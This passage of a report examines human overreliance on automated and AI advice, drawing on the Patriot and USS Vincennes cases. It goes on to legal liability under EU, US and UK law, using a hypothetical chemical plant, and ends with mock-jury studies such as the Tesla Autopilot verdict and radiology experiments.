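Training and procedures made the crews more likely to fire. The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its rules for self-defense. Kahn and colleagues cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, and criticism that training relied on rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

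That training suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. With that many flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once.

The investigators mostly blamed the system and the way the Army used it. Caplin told Parliament that there was no single cause, and FlightGlobal lists the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training among the key factors. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, researchers at the Army's laboratory had already recommended more effective operator control and reexamining how much expertise crews need. The board's public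 summary doesn't discuss punishing anyone. In it, the board also acknowledges that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, which is a good reason not to blame a particular crew.

### Correct information that a crew misread

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system tracked aircraft and displayed information about them, but Navy training left the judgment largely to the crew, so the case is closer to advice than to automation. Kahn and colleagues recount that later analysis found AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, so their error was to contradict the system's correct information rather than to rely on the system too much.

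Recovering what the system had identified raised the question of why trained people failed to take in correct information. An investigator who relied on the crew's reports might instead have concluded that the system had misled them. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. Kahn and colleagues emphasize this stress but don't say how many seconds the crew had or whether anyone was punished.

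Telling such a crew to be more skeptical of automation could have made matters worse, so an investigator has to establish whether the automation's advice was right before attributing an accident to overreliance.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

Three well-documented accidents can't show how common such errors are, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives a rough count. For the paper, three language models labeled 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and all three agreed that 147 of them (11%) involved overreliance.

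One of the researchers then labeled 100 entries by hand without seeing the models' answers. The published accuracy figures imply that the researcher agreed with 26 of the 37 entries the models had labeled as overreliance, and found overreliance in 11 of the other 63. If those rates held for the whole database, it would contain about 310 cases, more than twice the models' count. That estimate is very rough, both because it depends on one person's labels and because the paper describes a sample with 50 entries of each kind, not the 37 and 63 that its accuracy figures imply. The researchers recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

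Even if every label were correct, the database wouldn't show how often people rely too much on AI. It contains only reported incidents, so it leaves out most cases in which an operator followed wrong advice without consequence or caught the mistake in time. A rise in reports could mean that people rely on AI more carelessly, that more people use it, or that journalists pay more attention. The researchers' definition also covers incidents far from safety-critical work.

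The friendly-fire rate for the Patriot shootings depends on whether they are counted per engagement or per flight. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11. The same two shootings come to about one in 20,000 when divided by the 41,000 coalition flights. The rate per engagement matters to a commander deciding how far to trust a battery's decision to fire, while a pilot planning a flight is more concerned with the rate per flight.

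Incident databases are most useful for learning how accidents happen and which ones deserve a full investigation. To estimate how often its own operators fail, an employer needs to know how many times its system gave wrong advice and how many of those times an operator accepted it, including cases where nobody got hurt.

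## What the law demands of operators, employers and developers

The contractor injured at the invented chemical plant could sue the operator, the employer or the developer for compensation, and a prosecutor could bring criminal charges. A court would look at much the same evidence as an accident investigator, but would have to decide whether it meets a legal test. The basic tests are similar across much of Europe and the United States, though the details vary by country and state.

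### Negligence by the operator

To win a negligence claim against the operator, the contractor would have to prove that the operator owed people at the plant a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable operator, and caused the injury as a result. Causation is fairly simple here, because a radio call by about minute six would have revealed the cooling failure in time to start the standby pump.

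Carelessness is harder to prove. In the investigator's simulation, 14 of 20 comparable operators also followed the AI's plan. That would help the defense but wouldn't guarantee a win, because a court can find a common practice careless. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although such radios were not yet standard equipment. Reading a gauge is a similarly easy precaution, but the employer was better placed than a lone night operator to make it routine.

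### Two claims against the employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. The contractor would need to show that the operator was at fault, but not that the employer was. If the court accepted that most competent operators would have followed the plan, this claim would probably fail too. Under German law, the employer can also avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the operator carefully.

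The contractor could instead argue that the employer was itself negligent, since it left one person to handle the alarms and had no rule about gauge readings. The simulation that helps the operator would also support this argument, because it suggests that ordinary staff could not be expected to catch the mistake unaided.

American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

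cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

At the invented plant, requiring a gauge reading whenever several alarms go off together would take a field worker at most five hours a year. If an hour costs $60, the rule would cost at most $300 a year. If a gas release does $1 million of harm, the rule would be worth having as long as it prevented more than one release every 3,300 years or so.

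The employer's tests could become evidence against it. If the employer knew that operators failed to catch 60% of the AI's mistakes but changed nothing, the contractor would have a strong case. Not testing is hardly safer, because the contractor could argue that a careful employer would have tested.

Some legal systems make the owner of a dangerous plant pay for harm caused by escaping gas even if nobody was careless. The AI's part in the accident would then matter mainly if the owner tried to recover money from the developer. Some American states, however, limit what a contractor's workers can claim from the company that hired the contractor.

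### Product liability of the developer

In a typical product liability claim, the contractor has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

One wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a defect in a system that everyone expects to be wrong on 5 alarms out of 100. The contractor would need to identify a flaw in the design or the warnings, such as diagnosing cooling faults from a single sensor without telling the operator. An American court might also ask whether there was a reasonable alternative, such as adding a second sensor or a message showing how long the reading had stayed the same.

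Causation is hard to prove because people also make mistakes without AI. In the employer's simulated alarms, operators made 60 errors when the AI was wrong, and its advice accounted for a net 30 of them, or half. English and American courts generally require proof that something was more likely than not a cause, so these figures alone would not quite be enough for the contractor. Evidence about the particular operator could decide the question. For example, a record that the operator suspected the cooling pump before reading the AI's diagnosis would be much more persuasive than the averages.

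If the contractor claims that a warning was missing, it also has to show that the operator would have acted on one. The developer could reply that tired operators often overlook warnings.

The contractor does not have access to most of the evidence. The developer has the test results and design documents, and the employer has the logs and training records. The contractor may need a court order to learn that the diagnosis depended on one sensor.

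### Criminal liability

A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and serious charges against individuals usually require recklessness or gross negligence. Following a system that is right 95% of the time is much less blameworthy than either. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber crash, was in a much weaker legal position because her phone had been streaming a television show.

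Companies can commit safety offenses without anyone being reckless. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must protect people outside its workforce from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once prosecutors show that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. At the invented plant, the employer would have to explain why it could not spare a field worker for five hours a year. The Act also requires employees to take reasonable care, so an operator could face charges too.

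Prosecuting a developer can be harder because nobody may have foreseen the mistake. In *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), the Australian lawyer Avinash Singh says that no criminal offense in his country covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. Planned reforms would address this by making it an offense to fail to prevent harm. But the government's plans concern companies that build the most advanced AI, so they might not cover the supplier of a plant's alarm software.

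### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, with the heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. It doesn't give the contractor a right to compensation, though a breach could help prove a claim under other laws.

The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text in force since July 2026, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of their own automation bias. The Act mentions this bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations.

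Employers have separate duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must:

- follow the developer's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- report serious incidents
- keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months

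At the invented plant, the employer would struggle to argue that a single night operator with no rule about gauge readings had the necessary support. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could also be too short, because an injured person may have three years or more to sue. An employer that deletes its logs at six months could destroy the best evidence in the case, including evidence that would clear its operator.

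*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also notes that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A developer could display a warning about overreliance and claim to have complied, although general warnings have had little effect in experiments.

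### Whether the Act covers the plant

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product safety laws, which include many medical devices. A developer that sold a model of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

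Even after those dates, the system at the invented plant may not count as high-risk. Draft guidelines from the European Commission describe two ways an AI system can qualify. The first is through a list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't include chemical plants. The second covers AI systems that are certain regulated products or safety components of them. The plant's AI might qualify this way if it were a safety component of pressure equipment, for example.

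The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Its introductory text excludes systems meant only to assist users or improve efficiency, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. The developer and the contractor could each cite the Omnibus to support their position.

The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page leave it unclear when decision-support software is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns and other critical functions, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because then it only adds information to the decision. The second classification relies on the operator to check the advice effectively, but operators often fail to correct wrong advice.

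The Act covers other safety-critical work unevenly. It exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes and leaves most requirements for aircraft systems to aviation law. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery, and it also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Employers and developers must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

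The hypothetical plant would still have to follow other safety laws. EU rules on major industrial hazards require the companies that run the most dangerous sites to take all necessary measures to prevent serious accidents, whether or not they use AI.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) matters more to the contractor because it gives injured people a right to compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. If the plant's system was on the market earlier, the 1985 directive still applies, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

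Under the new Directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The developer of the plant's AI would therefore find it hard to blame the frozen sensor, since sensors fail fairly often. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court must also consider whether it failed to do so.

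The contractor still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but the Directive lets a court presume either one in several situations. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

| What the contractor shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product is defective | Useful if the developer withholds its tests on cooling faults |
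| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective | May depend on whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product is defective | Doubtful, because occasional wrong diagnoses are normal |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Plausible if the court accepts that relying on one sensor is a defect |
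| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both | Probably the best option if the system is too complex to examine |

If the AI Act classified the system as high-risk, the contractor might be able to prove a defect just by showing that the developer had broken Article 14. Otherwise, the contractor might have to show what level of safety people could expect from such a system.

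Under the Directive, a developer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission, such as an operator's failure to catch the mistake, contributed to the harm. If the AI was defective, the developer could owe the contractor full compensation even if the operator had been careless, though it might recover some of the money from the employer under national law. The developer could still argue that the product was safe when used with proper supervision, and therefore not defective.

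The result could have been different if the gas had injured the operator, because a court may reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault. An operator's overreliance could therefore lower the operator's own compensation, but not the contractor's.

An employer can also become liable as a manufacturer if it develops the AI for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside that developer's control and puts it into service. A plant that changed which sensors the AI used should check whether the change makes it liable in this way before restarting the system.

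### Getting hold of the records

Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This would help the contractor get the developer's test results. But if the contractor sued only the developer, this rule wouldn't require the employer to disclose its logs, because the employer wouldn't be a defendant.

Germany's new product liability law goes further by letting courts order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software companies, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and a court won't presume a defect if they fail to disclose.

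The German government's draft did not extend the disclosure rules to third parties. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about this at a hearing in April. A consumer representative thought the rules were too weak, while law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the power to extend them to third parties. Parliament later added the extension.

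Countries also differ in how much work a court can demand of a defendant. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft would limit orders to how existing evidence is presented, and wouldn't enforce them with fines. This could matter a great deal to a contractor who needs years of alarm data put into a form a judge can understand.

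EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to use the shortcut available when proof is excessively difficult, which could conflict with the Directive's aim of uniform rules.

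### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the directive as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that someone's fault led an AI system to cause damage. Without it, claims against a careless operator or employer depend on each country's own law.

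The withdrawal probably made less difference to decision support than to automation. The proposal's introductory text excluded cases in which a person assessed an AI's advice and then acted, on the grounds that causation was no harder to prove there than in cases without AI. That is true of the link between the operator's action and the gas release, but not of the link between the advice and the operator's decision.

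### How American law divides fault

In the United States, courts mostly divide damages by comparative fault, giving each party a percentage of the blame. In a hypothetical case where the contractor loses $1 million and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the employer, including the operator's share, and 40% to the developer, the employer's share of the damages would be $600,000 and the developer's would be $400,000.

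In some states each party pays only its own share, so the contractor gets $600,000 from the employer and $400,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the contractor loses that $400,000. In other states, at least in some kinds of case, the contractor can collect the full amount from either company, which then has to seek the other's share. A contractor who was also at fault would usually get less, and in many states a claimant who bears most of the blame gets nothing.

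States don't all agree on whether software is a product, but courts have treated some decision aids as products for decades. In 1981, in a case about an airliner that crashed near Las Vegas, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a chart for pilots was defective. The numbers on the chart were correct, but two drawings appeared to use the same scale when they didn't. Ten years later, the same court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product. It saw the charts, unlike the guide, as technical tools, and suggested that software might also count as a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do. Software that diagnoses plant alarms seems much closer to the chart than to the mushroom guide.

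### The trained user as a defense

The developer of the plant's AI could argue that it only had to warn the employer or the operator, because a trained user stood between its product and the victim. Drug makers have a version of this defense, the learned intermediary doctrine. They usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient.

This defense works best when the warning is adequate and the user can act on it. At the invented plant, nobody told the operator that the diagnosis and the screen relied on the same sensor. The defense mainly concerns warnings, so it may not defeat a claim that the design was unsafe. A user's mistake also doesn't usually free a manufacturer from liability if the mistake was foreseeable. In 2026 a federal judge in Florida let stand a verdict that held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash with Autopilot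 on, although the driver had admitted looking for his dropped phone. Researchers have studied automation bias for three decades, so a developer would find it hard to argue that overreliance was unforeseeable.

American medical device law also relies on the trained user. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has been exempt from device regulation. One condition is that the developer intends the software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software can meet this condition even if busy doctors don't carry out the review.

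California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. It leaves other defenses in place, including arguments about causation and other people's fault. The law will probably have little effect on cases involving decision support, because a developer's most likely defense is that the operator made the decision, which the law still allows.

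Two federal bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to developer liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI tools, provided the developers publish certain information about the tools. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act would make the trained user's role much more important, though a plant operator might not count as a professional under the bill.

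### Contract terms that shift the cost

Contracts for AI systems often state that the output is only advice, require the customer to verify it, and cap the developer's liability. These terms can decide which company bears the loss, but they don't usually bind an injured person who never agreed to them.

Suppose the contract at the invented plant caps the developer's liability to the employer at $50,000. If the contractor wins $1 million from the employer, the employer may be able to recover only $50,000 of it from the developer, however defective the AI was. The contract could also require the employer to reimburse the developer for third-party claims. The employer would then end up paying the full amount that the contractor might win from the developer.

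Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. British law similarly stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. Companies have more freedom to divide the cost among themselves. The Directive recognizes one such agreement, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waives the right to recover money from that company. Freeman and colleagues report that the draft laws in Germany and Slovakia left this rule out, and that Germany considered its existing contract law sufficient.

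A clause that requires the customer to verify every diagnosis may help the developer argue that it gave a warning. That argument would be less convincing if the developer had not disclosed what the diagnosis depended on, because the employer wouldn't know which check to use. Before signing, an employer should therefore ask for a list of the sensors behind each type of diagnosis and secure access to the developer's records in case of an accident. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them the information they might need to defend a claim and make clear who is responsible for safety updates.

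### Britain's protection for people in self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits a person's criminal liability when a machine takes over the driving completely. While a car that the government has authorized to drive itself is doing so, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and generally can't be guilty of offenses that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They are still responsible for other things, such as insurance.

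If the car signals the user to take over and the user fails to do so in the time allowed, the user can lose the immunity. The company behind the system has to keep it safe, and can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false safety information. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The law applies only if the car can travel safely without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene, so it wouldn't protect a test driver in Vasquez's position. A similar law for industry wouldn't protect the operator at the invented plant either, because the AI there only gives advice. Britain leaves such cases to ordinary negligence, workplace safety and product liability law. Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the UK, also has to implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

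### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The table compares where the law tends to leave an operator who causes an accident in each of these ways.

| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Liable under national law if careless. The developer may owe the victim full compensation if the system was defective. | Liable under national law if careless. Blaming the developer is difficult because the system was right. |
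| United States | A court may divide the fault among the operator, employer and developer. | Most of the fault is likely to fall on the operator and employer, if they were careless. |
| Self-driving cars in Britain | No advice to follow. The user-in-charge is generally immune while the car drives itself. | A user who takes over becomes the driver again. One who ignores a request to take over can lose the immunity. |

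Rejecting correct advice can leave an operator more exposed to liability, because the log contains the advice and makes it easy to show that following it would have prevented the harm. The AI Act requires developers to let people override high-risk systems, but this doesn't excuse a careless override.

Following or rejecting an AI's advice doesn't by itself prove carelessness. American courts usually judge doctors by what competent doctors in the same field would have done. A doctor who gives standard treatment is therefore fairly safe, even if an AI correctly recommended something unusual. One who abandons standard treatment on an AI's bad advice has a much weaker defense. This may change as AI becomes a normal part of practice, because ignoring it could then count as substandard care.

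Written procedures often play a similar role for a plant operator, so skipping a required gauge reading would count against the operator whatever the AI had advised. An operator who had asked for the reading would have a good defense whether they then relied on the AI or overruled it, even if the reading came too late, because the radio log would show that they had looked for independent evidence first.

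## How juries and the public divide the blame

An operator's liability often depends on whether other people think the operator was reasonably careful. In the United States, jurors who have never done the job may decide this. Few lawsuits over AI advice have reached a verdict, so the evidence on how jurors might judge an operator comes mostly from experiments with invented cases, along with one large trial about a car.

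### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past flashing lights and a stop sign at about 62 mph, crossed a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

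In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled a separate case with the victims' side, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that McGee had been negligent. They argued that Tesla was also at fault because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also criticized the name "Autopilot" for encouraging people to expect too much. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much," and said he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it (Michigan Public, *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, 2025).

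In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said that it had warned drivers repeatedly and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

Tesla's lawyer argued that the dropped phone must have caused the crash, because McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. But if Autopilot was on during many of those trips, that experience could also explain why he felt safe looking away.

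The verdict doesn't show which arguments persuaded the jury. Marquette University Law School takes it as a sign that the jurors accepted the main claims about Autopilot's design. Tesla blames the verdict on evidence that it says the jury should never have heard, including other accidents, Elon Musk's statements about self-driving cars, and a dispute over crash data. An expert hired by the plaintiffs had found data that Tesla had denied having. Tesla called this an honest mistake and noted in its motion that the judge had found no bad faith. The 33% is therefore a poor measure of how much jurors blame a design that encourages overreliance.

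### How the jury's percentages became $243 million

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla owed 33% of that. Tesla also owed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. CarPro reported the full awards, and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gave Tesla's share of each.

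| | Full loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | About $243 million |

McGee's 67% share of the fault came to about $86 million in damages, which Tesla didn't have to pay. Punitive damages made up more than four fifths of what Tesla did owe, so the total it owed is a poor measure of how the jury divided the fault.

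The two sides disagree about a pretrial agreement that limits punitive damages. Tesla says the limit is three times its own share of the losses, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times everyone's share, or $387 million on losses of $129 million, so the full $200 million punitive award would stand. Tesla has also argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages to its own share of the losses, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

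Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed, and business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce backed the company, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' attorneys replied that such verdicts give companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

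### Why a car crash is only a partial guide

Autopilot was controlling the car, not advising McGee, and he wasn't looking at the road. The operator at the invented chemical plant read the AI's diagnosis, thought about it and acted on it. Jurors might be more forgiving of someone who was paying attention but drew the wrong conclusion. But a developer whose system only gives advice can argue more convincingly that someone else made the final decision. It isn't clear which consideration would matter more to a jury.

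McGee was also driving his own car, so there was no employer to share the blame. A jury at the plant's trial would also have to consider staffing and procedures. The Tesla verdict doesn't show how much of the fault that jury would shift from the operator or the developer to the employer.

The victims in the Tesla case were bystanders, like the contractor at the plant, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla in most states. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to the school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. An injured plant operator who sued the developer might face similar difficulties.

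### Mock jurors and radiologists

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, changing one detail of a case and keeping the rest the same, as described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants read about two lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest.

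The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleeding in every version. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

Participants sympathized more with the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "all clear" results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until they are told it makes mistakes, and then sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it. That explanation fits cases of disagreement better than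 this one, because here the radiologist agreed with the AI. If the stated error rate was low, participants may have concluded that the bleeding was hard to see, since even a good system had missed it.

A defense lawyer could reasonably want such figures in evidence, but which ones would help depends on the operator's mistake. At the hypothetical plant, the AI's 95% record might make an operator who followed its wrong advice seem sensible, but it would make one who rejected correct advice look reckless.

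Bernstein's team then tested whether jurors care how a radiologist uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to one of two versions of the brain case. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

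When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of the mock jurors decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did. If the two groups of jurors were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

The second reading didn't help the patient, so jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for the extra care. The experiment can't show whether they valued the radiologist forming an independent opinion first or just looking twice. A hospital would want to know which, because two readings take more time. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, which is the case in which an operator's overreliance does harm.

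### Judging a doctor who accepts or rejects a recommendation

Both radiology experiments were about missed diagnoses, while *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) was about treatment. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so higher ratings mean less blame.

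Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings.

| What the doctor did | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
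| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Gave the larger dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, among doctors who gave the same dose, those who went against the AI were rated 1.22 points lower, whether that dose was standard or not. Departing from the standard dose lowered a doctor's rating by 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised. In effect, American participants gave more weight to whether the doctor had agreed with the AI than to whether the treatment was standard.

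Three years later, the penalty for American doctors who went against the AI was only 0.42 points. People may have become more used to AI making mistakes, but the two surveys also worded the question slightly differently. Among the German public, the penalty was 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the larger one. The penalty seems to vary a great deal, so a lawyer may be wrong to expect jurors to punish every doctor who overrules an AI.

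Most of the averages are also above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. In the radiology experiments, at least half of the mock jurors usually sided with the patient. The results may differ because the right dose seems like a matter of judgment, while bleeding visible on a scan seems like something a radiologist should find.

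German courts usually appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient than the public, but they also rated a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). They came from four academic hospitals, and few may have had the experience of a court expert.

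About a third of the people who completed the 2020 experiment failed its comprehension checks, but Tobia and colleagues got similar results when they included those people. A more serious limitation is that both experiments on chemotherapy doses used the same written case. Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with one another, which could weaken or reverse a first impression.

### Blaming the person, the machine or the management

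How much people blame one party also depends on who else could be at fault. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, but they blamed the machine less when both had. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that courts might therefore treat manufacturers too leniently.

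An operator who follows wrong advice is in a similar position, because both the AI and the operator have made a mistake. The Tesla jury's division of fault is only weak evidence of a general tendency to excuse machines. McGee had taken his eyes off the road at 62 mph, and jurors could have blamed him for most of the crash for that reason alone.

Workers assign blame differently when managers are among the options. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports a survey of 514 Americans in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. They read about a safety procedure that contained an error. The researchers randomly varied whether a person had written it, an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or an AI had drafted it without review.

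When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% of respondents blamed the company's leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The combined share for leadership and the safety department was 56%, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups of respondents were about equal in size, the gap between 56% and 49% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 56% and 39% probably isn't. In the reviewed case, some of the blame may have shifted to the reviewer.

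An employer that assigns someone to check an AI's output may reduce its own share of the blame, even if that person lacks the time, evidence or authority to find mistakes.

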